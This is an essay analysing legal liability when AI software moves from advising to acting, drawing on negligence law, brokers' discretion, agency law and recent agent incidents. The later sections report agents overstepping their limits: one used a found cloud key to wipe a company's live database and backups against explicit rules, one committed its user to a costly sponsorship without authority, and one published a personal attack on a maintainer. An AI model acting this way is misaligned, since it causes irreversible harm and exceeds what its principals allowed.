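In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor after men from a tug adjusted its lines. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, its attendant, had been away since the previous afternoon without a good excuse. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss because of the bargee's absence.

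Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L. The court held only that the company should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, when crews were constantly moving barges around a busy wartime harbour, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. Hand remarked that the barge must not be the bargee's prison, and he declined to decide whether the bargee had to be aboard at night.

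The case fits the clinic unusually well because it was about whether a company must pay a person to stand by in case someone else's work goes wrong. Hand thought that the tug's men would have ignored any protest from the bargee about the mooring lines, but that the bargee could have helped afterwards by finding the leak and calling for help. By the same reasoning, a clinic might have to pay someone to look for dangerous renewals after the software has sent them, even if having someone approve every renewal beforehand is not worth the cost.

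A precaution seldom removes a risk completely, so P in Hand's formula should be how much the precaution reduces the probability of harm, as Weil explains in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*. Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that Hand's own test differed somewhat from the one modern economists use.

Suppose a confirmation step costs $0.50 per decision and cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.4%. The step saves more than it costs only if an error costs more than $31.25. If an error costs $100, the step prevents an average loss of $1.60 per decision, so a careful company would add it. If an error costs $20, the step prevents an average loss of only $0.32, and the company could reasonably leave it out.

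Human confirmation is less worthwhile if the reviewer hardly looks. If a $0.50 review cuts errors only from 2% to 1.8%, it is worth paying for only when an error costs more than $250. Confirmation is also less worthwhile if a cheaper precaution is available. Suppose an automated check costs one cent and stops 70% of the errors, leaving a rate of 0.6%. A reviewer who catches 80% of the rest lowers the rate to 0.12%. If an error costs $100, that saves $0.48 per action, slightly less than the review costs. Without the automated check, the same reviewer would save $1.60 per action.

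American courts can rarely put reliable numbers into the formula, and many lawyers treat it as an ideal to approximate. English judges have been less comfortable with it. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman standing outside her home. Weil notes that Lord Reid considered how likely and how serious such an injury was but thought it wrong to consider how hard it would be to prevent. In Lord Reid's view, if cricket created a substantial risk, people should not play it there at all. The club won because the risk was extremely small. His view has an obvious appeal for people exposed to such a risk, but English courts have since taken the cost of precautions into account.

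The Hand formula and the break-even rate can give opposite answers. For the company whose errors cost $20, dropping the confirmation step saves $0.50 per decision and causes $0.32 of extra harm. This is acceptable under the Hand formula, because total costs fall by $0.18, but not under the break-even rate, because more people get hurt. The people who suffer the errors may well prefer the cheaper service if they also get the $0.50, but if the company keeps it and strangers suffer the $0.32, those strangers have good reason to complain.

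Weil's main objection to the formula is that a company can take every precaution worth its cost and still leave victims to bear the remaining harm. If 2% of decisions are wrong and each error loses $20, that harm averages $0.40 per decision, or $400,000 a year for a system that makes a million decisions a year. Weil adds that courts seldom compare one way of doing something with another. They ask whether someone drove an SUV carefully, not whether a smaller car would have been enough. A court could likewise examine how carefully a company ran its agent without considering whether the company should have used an adviser instead.

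### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The Hand formula can show that a precaution is worth taking without settling who should take it. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed making the "cheapest cost avoider" liable, meaning whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that he wanted to minimise the combined cost of injuries, of avoiding them, of spreading losses and of running the legal system. On this view, simple rules that identify the right party would do better than a long inquiry into fault.

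For the unread hospital letter, the cheapest cost avoider is probably the developer. Suppose it could spend $200,000 to make the software detect scanned documents and stop. Otherwise, 2,000 clinics would each have to spend $5,000 a year on someone to look for them, a total of $10 million a year. But if the developer cannot know that one clinic files its letters in an unusual folder, that clinic can prevent the mistake far more cheaply.

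Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, uses Calabresi's principle to argue that developers should do more to make their systems understandable, because this costs less than having every user supervise a system nobody understands. Htin also applies the Hand formula to the reviewer. If a hospital buys a tool because it detects patterns in scans that doctors can't, Htin argues, the burden of checking its findings "effectively approaches infinity" and the negligence calculation breaks down. That conclusion goes too far, because even if the doctor was not careless for failing to check, the hospital is not excused if it could have tested the tool on old scans with known diagnoses.

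*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) points out that the idea of a cheapest cost avoider is limited because it assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone. Often the cheapest way to prevent harm is for both to take precautions, as when the developer halves the number of wrong recommendations and the doctor catches most of the rest.

Shavell's earlier article, *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), draws a related distinction between unilateral and bilateral accidents. In a unilateral accident, only the injurer can realistically reduce the risk, as when a surgeon performs the wrong procedure on an anaesthetised patient. In a bilateral accident, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, the victim's behaviour also affects the risk. The metformin patient's case is closer to the surgical one, although she could mention her hospital test. When the software only advises, however,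 the developer and the doctor can both reduce the risk, so the law has to give each of them a reason to take care.

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a manufacturer that sells predictions to a user whose decisions may injure somebody else. If the user judges the system's accuracy correctly, making her pay for all the harm works best. She then has a reason to check the predictions carefully, and the manufacturer has a reason to improve the software because she will pay less for it if it is inaccurate. If she overestimates its accuracy, both reasons weaken, and shifting some of the liability to the manufacturer can help.

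De Chiara and colleagues are less favourable to user liability even when users make no such error. In their model, the user cannot see how much the developer has invested in accuracy, so the developer has little reason to invest unless it is liable. Making the user liable is worthwhile only if it gets her to check. The two models differ mainly in whether buyers know how accurate the system is. A large hospital that tests software on its own records might know, but a three-doctor clinic relying on a brochure probably doesn't.

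The main reason for making the reviewer or the clinic pay part of the damages is to encourage checking, so it no longer applies once there is no reviewer. The clinic still needs some incentive to take care, because it decides which patients the software handles and whether anybody audits it. But most of the remaining care is in the design and testing, which the developer controls.

Shavell (2019) analyzes this change for cars in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*. When nobody drives, the driver's fault no longer matters, and the law can influence only the safety of the vehicle and the number of miles it travels. For renewal software, the equivalents are the quality of the software and the number of renewals.

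Negligence law is better at controlling how carefully a company makes each decision than how many decisions it makes. Suppose a company has taken every worthwhile precaution, at $0.50 per decision, and an average of $0.40 in harm remains. Each decision costs society $0.90, but a company that is liable only for carelessness pays $0.50. It will therefore sell decisions that are worth only $0.60 to its customers, and each of those leaves society $0.30 worse off. Shavell's 1980 article shows that this problem is worst when the victims are strangers. Customers who understand the risk to themselves will count it as part of the price and buy less, but pedestrians have no say in how many taxi rides other people take.

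### Choosing a baseline

So far the acting system has had to match the advising system and its reviewer, but other baselines are possible. Suppose the acting software does harm in 0.7% of cases, compared with 0.5% for the advising system and its reviewer, 1% for the average doctor working without software, and 0.2% for the best product on the market. The acting software is then safer than the average doctor but less safe than the other two.

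The old pair is the right baseline for finding out whether a clinic's own patients will be worse off after the switch. But it gives a careless clinic an easy target. If its doctor catches 10% of errors, the limit is 1.9%, while a clinic with a careful doctor has to meet 0.5%. A company could also run a meaningless review for a year and then show that removing it did no harm. To prevent this, a court or regulator could use the catch rate that a competent reviewer achieves with enough time and information. That rate should be realistic, since even good reviewers miss errors.

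Debates about self-driving cars more often use the average person as the comparison. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the usual starting point as "positive risk balance", meaning that the automated vehicle is no riskier than one with a human driver. Koopman and Widen discuss how hard it is to make this comparison fairly in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. A robotaxi might be a new car on streets its operator has chosen, while the human average includes old cars on icy roads. Renewal software has the same advantage if it handles the routine requests and doctors handle the difficult ones.

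The average accident rate is also the wrong measure of legal care, because it includes drunk and exhausted drivers, whose driving no court would accept as reasonable. A system that only matches that rate does worse than a sober, attentive driver.

Requiring every system to match the best one available would be too strict, because every clinic that owned the second-best product would count as careless. The Hand formula sets a more moderate standard. If an error costs $100, cutting the error rate from 0.7% to 0.2% prevents an average loss of $0.50 per decision. A careful clinic would therefore switch if the better product cost ten cents more per decision, but not if it cost a dollar more.

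Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory* (2024) makes a similar point about doctors who decline to use a diagnostic AI system or who overrule it. Better average results do not by themselves create a duty to follow the system, since the standard of care also depends on the gravity of the harm, the burden of precautions and the usefulness of the defendant's activity. Likewise, outperforming the average doctor should not by itself qualify software to act. When a clinic wants to remove a reviewer, the most defensible baseline is the old system with a competent reviewer, because patients would lose that protection.

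### When a strict limit costs lives

A limit can be too strict. Suppose a country's clinics issue ten million renewals a year and 0.5% of them do harm, causing 50,000 injuries. Acting software that did harm in 0.4% of renewals would cut this to 40,000. If the regulator insists on 0.1% and the developer takes three years to reach it, the delay will allow 30,000 injuries that the software could have prevented, some of them fatal.

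This is a strong argument against any limit stricter than break-even, but it doesn't support a looser one. Software that fails the break-even test would hurt more people than it saved, unless it also reached patients who would otherwise have gone untreated.

Even against the stricter limit, the argument depends on what the developer would do after getting permission early. If the developer would have reached 0.1% in three years anyway, the strict rule causes 30,000 injuries with no later benefit. If the developer would have stopped improving at 0.4%, the strict rule prevents 30,000 injuries in every year after the third, which makes up for the delay within a year. A regulator could avoid much of this problem by allowing the software at 0.4% and announcing a lower limit for later.

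A small change in the error limit can also decide whether a system may act at all. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation* (2026) calculated what share of decisions about suspicious transactions a company could automate while keeping errors within a set limit. Under the study's main settings, the shares in three datasets were 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3%. With a limit of 0.1% on wrongly approved transactions, they were 0%, 67.4% and 3.4%. A regulator who chose that limit might therefore ban automation in one business and change nothing in another. Old evidence also reduced how much could be automated. When the researchers allowed for conditions changing by 2.5% per period since the last audit, the first two shares fell from their original levels to 5.4% and the third to 59.5%.

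The strongest objections to relying on total lives saved concern who gets hurt. Suppose the sickest 1,000 of a clinic's 10,000 patients also attend a hospital that sends scanned letters. With a reviewer, 0.5% of each group is injured, which is 5 of the hospital's patients and 45 of the others. The acting software injures 25 of the hospital's patients and 15 of the others. Total injuries fall from 50 to 40, but the sickest patients are five times as likely to be injured.

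Koopman and Widen want automated vehicles to do more than reduce overall risk. Their makers should also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, and the computer should not drive in ways that would count as negligent for a human. A good average record doesn't excuse a person's negligence either, so a surgeon who has saved hundreds of patients is still liable for carelessly operating on the wrong knee.

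The clinic could apply the break-even limit separately to patients with outside records and send their renewals to a doctor until the software meets it. That would keep most of the benefit and remove most of the new harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a similar division, with individual approval only for decisions above a certain value or affecting vulnerable people, and lighter supervision elsewhere. The number of groups has to be limited, because anyone who divides patients finely enough will find a group that did worse by chance. It makes sense to choose the groups in advance, where there is a reason to expect trouble, such as a hospital that still sends scanned letters.

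The other objection is that some people never agreed to the risk they face. A patient can at least ask her clinic whether a person checks her renewals, and go elsewhere if she dislikes the answer, but a company that loses its files to somebody else's agent had no such choice. Weil would accept the ordinary negligence standard for harm between parties to a voluntary transaction, but wants injurers to bear more of the cost when they harm strangers.

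However, lack of consent can't determine what error rate is acceptable. Pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either, and the people a safer system would have saved did not agree to wait for it. Lack of consent is a better argument for compensating the people who are harmed. In the earlier example, dropping the confirmation step saved the company $0.50 per decision and cost other people $0.32, so the company could compensate them in full and still be $0.18 better off. If the savings could not cover full compensation, the change would not be worth making.

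## Acting under delegated authority

People in some jobs have always been able to either advise or act. A stockbroker can suggest that a client sell her shares or, if she has authorized him, sell them and tell her afterwards. American courts impose more duties on a broker who can trade without asking, which makes brokers a useful precedent for AI systems that move from advice to action.

### Brokers with and without discretion

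When a customer approves every trade, lawyers call the account non-discretionary. In *Leib v. Merrill Lynch* (1978), a federal court in Michigan set out what the broker owes such a customer. He must study a stock before recommending it, explain the risks, disclose any personal interest, avoid misstating important facts, get permission before trading and carry out orders promptly. But his duties end when the trade is complete, so he does not have to warn the customer if the shares later fall.

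A broker with discretion over an account picks the trades himself. The court said that for as long as he runs the account, he must manage it to fit the customer's needs, follow the market and respond to changes, report each trade, and explain the risks of his general approach.

Whether a broker is liable for a client's losses can depend on who controls the account. Henryk de Kwiatkowski bet billions of dollars on currency futures through the broker Bear Stearns and lost more than $200 million. A jury found the firm negligent and awarded him $111.5 million. In 2002 the federal appeals court in New York overturned the award because he had controlled his own account and the firm had no continuing duty to advise or warn him between trades.

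That court allowed for exceptions, such as a client too unsophisticated to really control the account. *Leib* had already held that a broker without formal discretion who takes over an account in practice owes the same duties as one with written authority. Signs of this include an inexperienced customer and trades made without her approval. A doctor who approves a renewal every six seconds has about as much control over the renewals as that customer has over her shares.

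The EU's investment rules, MiFID II, also separate advice from discretionary management, and the UK kept the distinction after leaving the EU. Under both sets of rules, an adviser making a personal recommendation and a manager trading at its own discretion must each check that the investment suits the client. The manager must also send regular statements, and in the EU it must tell a retail client by the end of the day if the portfolio has fallen 10% since the last statement. So the manager is not held to a higher standard in choosing investments, and most of its extra duties apply between decisions.

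There are good reasons to hold brokers to a higher standard when they trade without asking the client first. A client who approves each trade can stop a bad one, and at least knows what she owns. Once she hands over the decisions, she usually stops watching the account, so someone else has to watch it. A broker who earns commission can also profit from trades she doesn't need, and without a veto she may not find out until the money is gone.

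Suppose the metformin patient's hospital letter reaches the clinic a week after the renewal. Software that made a single recommendation has arguably finished its job by then, but software that manages her prescriptions for the year is more like a discretionary manager, so the clinic should make sure that it reads new results and cancels the remaining refills. The brokers' cases do not bind a court hearing a medical claim, but their reasoning applies here because nobody at the clinic now follows her treatment between renewals.

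These cases also involve duties of loyalty, which are separate from care. A broker with discretion is a fiduciary, and many of his duties exist to keep him loyal. If a developer charges the clinic for each renewal, it has a conflict of interest like that of a broker paid by commission, and testing the software more carefully won't remove it.

### Actual and apparent authority

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the agent has "power to affect the principal's legal relations", subject to the principal's right of control (quoted in Desai and Riedl, 2026, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*).

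An agent has actual authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on the principal's words or conduct. Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led an outsider to believe. Suppose the clinic privately tells its purchasing manager to spend no more than $5,000 on any order. She orders $8,000 of test strips from a supplier that knows her job title and has filled larger orders for her before. She had no actual authority to place the order, but the clinic probably has to pay, because it gave her the job and the supplier had no way to know about the limit. The clinic can then try to recover its loss from her.

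Those rules mostly concern contracts. When somebody gets hurt, the question is usually vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. A client does not generally pay for the wrongs of an independent contractor. In the United States, whether a worker is an employee or a contractor depends largely on who has the right to control how the work is done. If the clinic's own delivery driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the clinic is liable, but if it had booked a courier firm, the cyclist would normally have to sue that firm.

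An employer also escapes vicarious liability if the employee has stopped doing the employer's work. In the English case *Joel v Morison* (1834), the judge described a driver who does this as "going on a frolic of his own". The employer remains liable if a driver makes a detour to buy a sandwich, but not if he takes the van to the seaside for the weekend.

An employee who disobeys instructions is not necessarily on a frolic. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Co* (1862), a bus company had forbidden its drivers to race or obstruct rival buses. One driver pulled across a rival's path anyway and caused a collision. The company was liable because he was still doing his job of driving the bus, even though he did it in a prohibited way. The case fits AI agents well because many of their failures involve pursuing the right goal by a forbidden method.

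### Rules for software that is not a person

Strictly speaking, none of this law applies to software. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent. Vicarious liability also requires a wrong by someone else, and a program cannot commit one because it owes no legal duties. Rules about appearances are easier to apply to software because they depend on what the user did and what the outsider reasonably believed. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, a program can form a contract for its user even if no person reviewed what it did.

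Rules that depend on intention are harder to apply. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without permission. If a company's agent breaks into a stranger's server while trying to finish a report, nobody at the company intended it. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that hacking laws are badly equipped to extend liability to agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes Weil's warning that existing law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

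In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin compare AI programs to agents that act for human principals but have no intentions of their own. They therefore want courts to hold the people and companies behind the programs to objective standards, such as reasonable care, strict liability or a presumption that an actor intends the foreseeable results of what it does. This would change little in negligence law, where reasonable care is already an objective standard. Its main effect would be on areas like defamation and fraud, where a company might otherwise avoid liability by giving a job to software that cannot know a statement is false.

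Another approach is to look to the intention of whoever wrote the program. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, left its market almost empty of orders. Software belonging to B2C2, a trading firm, had a fallback price for such moments. It sold ether, a cryptocurrency, at about 250 times the going rate to customers whose positions the exchange was closing automatically. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the buyers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 must have known of the mistake, but nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades when they happened.

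Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled four to one for B2C2 on the contract claim in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). The majority looked at what the programmer had known or believed between writing the program and the time of the trades, and found that he had not expected to trade with people making a mistake. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the mistake obvious.

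The majority's test works for B2C2's software because the software was deterministic. It always gave the same output for the same input, so the programmer's beliefs about prices explained what it did. The test works badly for an agent built on a language model, because the engineers who trained the model had no view about any particular bargain, and the user may have typed one sentence and not been watching when the agent acted. Mance's test is easier to apply to such an agent, and it is closer to the objective standards that Ayres and Balkin want.

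Desai and Riedl object to applying agency law directly to software, because human agents behave partly out of fear of being sacked or sued, and a program has no such fears. They would instead use agency law as a specification, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and have engineers meet it by other means, such as the application programming interface (API), the set of requests that one program accepts from another. If a hotel's API refuses any booking without a valid payment, even a disobedient AI agent cannot make an unpaid booking. They also say that current engineering has no good equivalent of a human agent's duty of loyalty. A travel agent who takes a hotel's commission has to disclose it, and Desai and Riedl want developers to train AI agents to handle such conflicts of interest too.

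This is sensible advice about preventing harm, and a limit in software is more dependable than a threat of dismissal. But it doesn't settle who pays when nobody built the limit. An API can also make matters worse if it accepts a destructive request from anyone with the right key.

### Authorised goals, unauthorised means

Sebastian Heyneman wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos, or at least to arrange some meetings there. He gave the job to an AI agent and went to sleep. According to Yao's summary of a March 2026 New York Times report, the agent contacted people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and accepted a corporate sponsorship deal costing 24,000 francs (about $31,000). When Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

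Heyneman had not given the agent actual authority to buy a sponsorship, since someone who asks for meetings would not reasonably expect a $31,000 bill. Whether the agent had apparent authority is less clear. If the messages came from Heyneman's own email account in his name, the businessman had some reason to think that Heyneman had authorized them. If they came from an address that identified an AI assistant, a careful businessman might have asked for confirmation before accepting such a large promise. Swiss law might well have governed the contract, and the dispute apparently ended without a ruling.

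In the second incident, a coding agent destroyed the data of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. In late April 2026 the agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of its systems used for testing. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent ran into a credential problem, then used a key to PocketOS's cloud account, which it found in an unrelated file, to wipe a storage volume. This erased the live database and its backups in about nine seconds, and neither the agent nor the cloud provider asked anyone to confirm.

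The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it. Brinsa, a consultant, argues that it still stayed within the access it had, and that access affects how much damage is possible more than instructions do. He is right about the damage, but access is not the same as authority. An employee who finds the key to the safe in a colleague's drawer can open the safe, but that doesn't mean she is allowed to. PocketOS had, however, left a key that could delete live data where the agent could find it, which bears on whether PocketOS was careless.

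The rental businesses had even less say in what happened. If they sue over lost bookings, PocketOS will struggle to argue that the agent was acting outside its assigned work, because it was trying to fix a fault blocking that work. On the reasoning in *Limpus*, the agent's breach of the written rules would not help PocketOS either. PocketOS might have a claim of its own against Cursor's maker or the cloud provider, but they could reply that it had left the key unsecured.

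In February 2026, Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains open-source software, reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack after its proposed code change was rejected. According to Yao, the agent's operator had told it to find bugs, submit fixes, respond to comments and write a blog. The operator used very short prompts and did not read the post before it was published.

Suppose such a post makes a false factual claim. In the United States, a private individual suing for defamation must show at least negligence about whether the claim was true, while a public figure must show that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. An operator who never read the post could argue that they did not know what was in it. This is a weak defence against a private individual, because giving a program a blog and never looking at it is fairly clearly careless. It might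 succeed against a public figure, which is the sort of gap that worries Ayres and Balkin.

### Yao's four questions

Yao sorts harmful steps by how the person's plan relates to the system's. The AI may follow the person, who sets a goal and leaves the method to the AI, or the person may follow the AI, as when a doctor signs what the software recommends. Yao does not count it as this kind of collaboration when the AI is only a tool under step-by-step control, like a calculator, or when it drifts into a goal that nobody gave it.

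A court would classify a step by looking in the system's log for answers to four questions. Yao applies this scheme to the Davos and blogging agents, and it can be applied to PocketOS in the same way.

| Question | Davos sponsorship | Deleted database | Published attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a person set an overall goal? | Yes, a speaking slot or meetings | Yes, coding work on a test system | Yes, fixing bugs and blogging |
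| Do the logged steps connect that goal to the harmful act? | Yes, sponsorship was a way in | Yes, the agent was trying to clear a fault | Doubtful, since an attack on a person fixes no bugs |
| Was the act within the agent's stated scope and permissions? | Messages probably were, the commitment was not | The key allowed it, the written rules did not | Blogging was, a personal attack was not |
| Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

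The classification depends mostly on the second question. If the steps connect, the AI was following a person, even if it chose its method badly; otherwise, it had drifted. The fourth question does not affect the classification, but if the answer is yes, the AI should have asked for approval first.

Yao then borrows a rule about people for each class. When the person follows the AI, Yao compares the user to a professional taking a consultant's advice, who has to question the advice but can blame the consultant for hiding its weaknesses. When the AI follows a person, Yao compares the AI to an independent contractor, so the user is generally not liable for methods they neither controlled nor knowingly approved. Responsibility moves to the developer or deployer that let the agent use those methods. When the AI has drifted, which Yao calls a "computational frolic", the user's liability ends and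 the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

The frolic comparison is the weakest. A driver on a frolic is serving his own purposes, so it seems fair to make him pay instead of his employer. An agent gains no enjoyment from a detour, and nobody can recover money from it. Yao avoids leaving the victim with nothing by making the developer liable, and in California AB 316 would stop the developer from pleading the agent's autonomy as a defence. But that outcome comes from product liability, and the frolic rule adds little to it. The boundary of a frolic still matters a great deal because it determines who is liable, and logs will often support either reading. If the blogging agent wrote its attack to get its code accepted, the step connects to the goal and the operator may be partly liable. If it wrote the attack for no such reason, the developer is liable even without fault.

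### Should users escape liability for means they did not choose?

Yao's contractor rule is obviously appealing in Heyneman's case. He asked for meetings and woke up to find that the agent had agreed to a five-figure payment. He could not have predicted this, while the developer could have made the agent stop before agreeing to any payment.

Suppose the organisers, the other party to the deal, had turned away another sponsor offering 20,000 francs because they thought Heyneman had taken the place. If he owes nothing, they bear a loss caused by an agent he chose. Comparing the agent to an independent contractor does not settle whether he is liable, because independent contractors bind their clients all the time. A lawyer in private practice can settle a client's case if the client has authorised it, whether or not the client controlled how she negotiated. Heyneman's liability depends on whether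 the agent had actual or apparent authority. If the organisers reasonably relied on appearances that he created, he should answer to them first and then claim against the developer.

For injuries and damage, Yao's version of the control test is more favorable to users than the usual American one. Under the Restatement, somebody is an employee if the principal controls the manner of the work or has the *right* to control it, even if that right is never used. The user of an agent can normally restrict its permissions, interrupt it or switch it off, so on that test many users look more like employers than like clients of a courier firm. If courts looked only at the control a user actually exercised, an operator who gave an agent a vague instruction such as "promote my project" and never checked on it would be better protected than one who gave it careful directions.

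Yao sees part of this danger and accepts that a user who knowingly grants blanket payment authority, or ignores warning signs, may share the blame. A user's informed and specific choice to let the agent run by itself can also count against them, but it does not excuse a developer whose agent had permission only to send replies but invented accusations. These exceptions are sensible, but they cover a large share of real cases because people who use agents every day tend to turn off approvals. The remaining rule is close to ordinary negligence, in which each party answers for the risks it could have reduced.

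In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an independent contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority could be liable for the contractor's negligence, because the school had taken on the child's care and delegated part of that care. For much the same reason, a clinic whose software renews prescriptions could not simply blame the developer. If the clinic escaped liability because the software had chosen how to do the task, the patient would have to sue a developer she may never have heard of.

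So users should often be able to recover the loss from the developer, but less often be able to refuse to compensate the injured person. Yao's argument is convincing about recovery from the developer, but much less so about refusing compensation. The difference matters most when the developer is insolvent or abroad, because the user then bears a loss that would otherwise fall on the injured person.

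### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

Despite its name, Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard judges the developer's design, not the agent's behaviour. It has four requirements. The system must ask for confirmation before risky actions. It must show its sources and how uncertain it is whenever a person might rely on its recommendations. During long tasks, it must check that it is still pursuing the user's goal, for instance by letting its permissions expire or limiting how many operations it can perform before somebody renews them. The developer or deployer must also keep records that nobody can alter undetected.

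Yao argues that courts could apply this standard more easily than a test of whether an AI's output was reasonable, because an expert can check the code for a feature. That is true, but a feature can exist and do little. When shown a confirmation prompt, most testers in Anthropic's experiment still approved the dangerous command. Yao concedes that users may get used to clicking through such prompts and that the standard needs testing. A court should therefore want evidence that the safeguards worked, as well as proof that the developer installed them.

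A spending cap does not depend on anyone watching the agent, but it has to limit what the agent agrees to as well as what it pays. Had Heyneman's agent carried a payment card with a 500-franc limit, it could still have promised 24,000 francs in an email. In the PocketOS case, the easiest safeguard may have been for the cloud provider to require a second step before deleting a volume together with its backups.

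The record-keeping requirement is the most useful part of the proposal. Yao's method relies on logs, and the company that keeps them often has the most to lose from them. If the logs are missing or suspiciously incomplete, Yao would let a court infer that the missing records were unfavorable to that company, or put the burden of proof on it. Without such a rule, a developer could improve its position in court by recording less.

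### The Federal Trade Commission's position

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, told a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", Brinsa reports. He said that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody wonders what to do about the tool. He added that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what people told it to do.

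The PocketOS case doesn't fit that last claim well, since its agent broke the rules it had been given. But Ferguson's main point still holds, because people gave the agent its access and decided whether anything would stop it.

Ferguson's remarks do not settle whether an agent is its developer's tool or its user's. Someone who "tells a tool to do something" sounds like the user, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the same month that the way to guarantee safety is to make "the creators" liable. Stanciuc, summarising a Bloomberg report, notes that it remains unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it would pay. Ferguson's own record does not suggest that he favours automatic liability for developers. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that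 a provider of a product with lawful uses is responsible only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to break the law. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

FTC Chair Ferguson told lawmakers in April that the agency should not become an overarching regulator of AI, and he wants to rely on its existing powers over unfair and deceptive practices (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). The agency has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR that reportedly covers their controls on agents. Ferguson's remarks suggest how the agency may use its powers, but they are not a rule or a court decision. Those powers would also do little for the metformin patient, because the federal statute that grants them does not let injured people sue.

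Two proposals in Congress address developers' liability more fully. Under the one from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a developer would be liable if it had not reasonably restricted what its models can do as hackers, so liability would still depend on the care it took. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

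## Negligence, product defect or strict liability

Legislatures and courts have options beyond the two proposals in Congress. Under every standard in the table, the claimant must also show that she suffered a kind of harm the law covers and that the defendant's conduct or system caused it.

| Standard | What else the claimant must prove | What care is enough | What changes when the system acts |
|---|---|---|---|
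| Negligence (England, Singapore, United States) | A duty of care, and carelessness by the developer or deployer | What a reasonable company would have done | The company has to replace the checks a user used to make |
| Design defect (California) | That the design contributed to the harm; the company must then justify it | A design whose benefits outweigh its risks | Missing controls on the system's actions can be a flaw |
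| EU Product Liability Directive | That the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect | Care alone is no defence | People can expect protection from unwanted actions |
| Human benchmark (proposed) | That a reasonable person would not have done what the machine did | The machine must act reasonably, however carefully the company built it | The comparison is with someone doing the job, not someone advising on it |
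| Strict liability (proposed) | That the rule covers this activity | No amount | The company pays for errors that users used to catch |

### Custom and testing

To win a negligence claim, the metformin patient has to name something that a reasonable developer or clinic would have done differently. She can point to custom, meaning what other companies in the trade normally do. If most renewal software stops when a chart contains an unread document, a developer whose software continues will struggle to explain why.

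Following custom does not guarantee a defence, though. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a gale because they had no working radios and missed the storm warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. The customs of AI developers are a few years old at most, and the companies that set them would benefit from a low standard.

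Ramakrishnan cites some scholars who would hold AI developers to a professional standard of care, like the one applied to doctors. That standard could be more lenient than ordinary negligence, because American courts have traditionally let the medical profession's own customs largely determine what care a doctor owes.

Much of the evidence about a developer's care will come from its testing. In a California lawsuit, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after allegedly being encouraged by ChatGPT, claims that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that the model passed. Ramakrishnan observes that courts have never needed neuroscience to decide whether a person was careless, and a jury can likewise decide between these accounts without understanding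 the model's internal workings.

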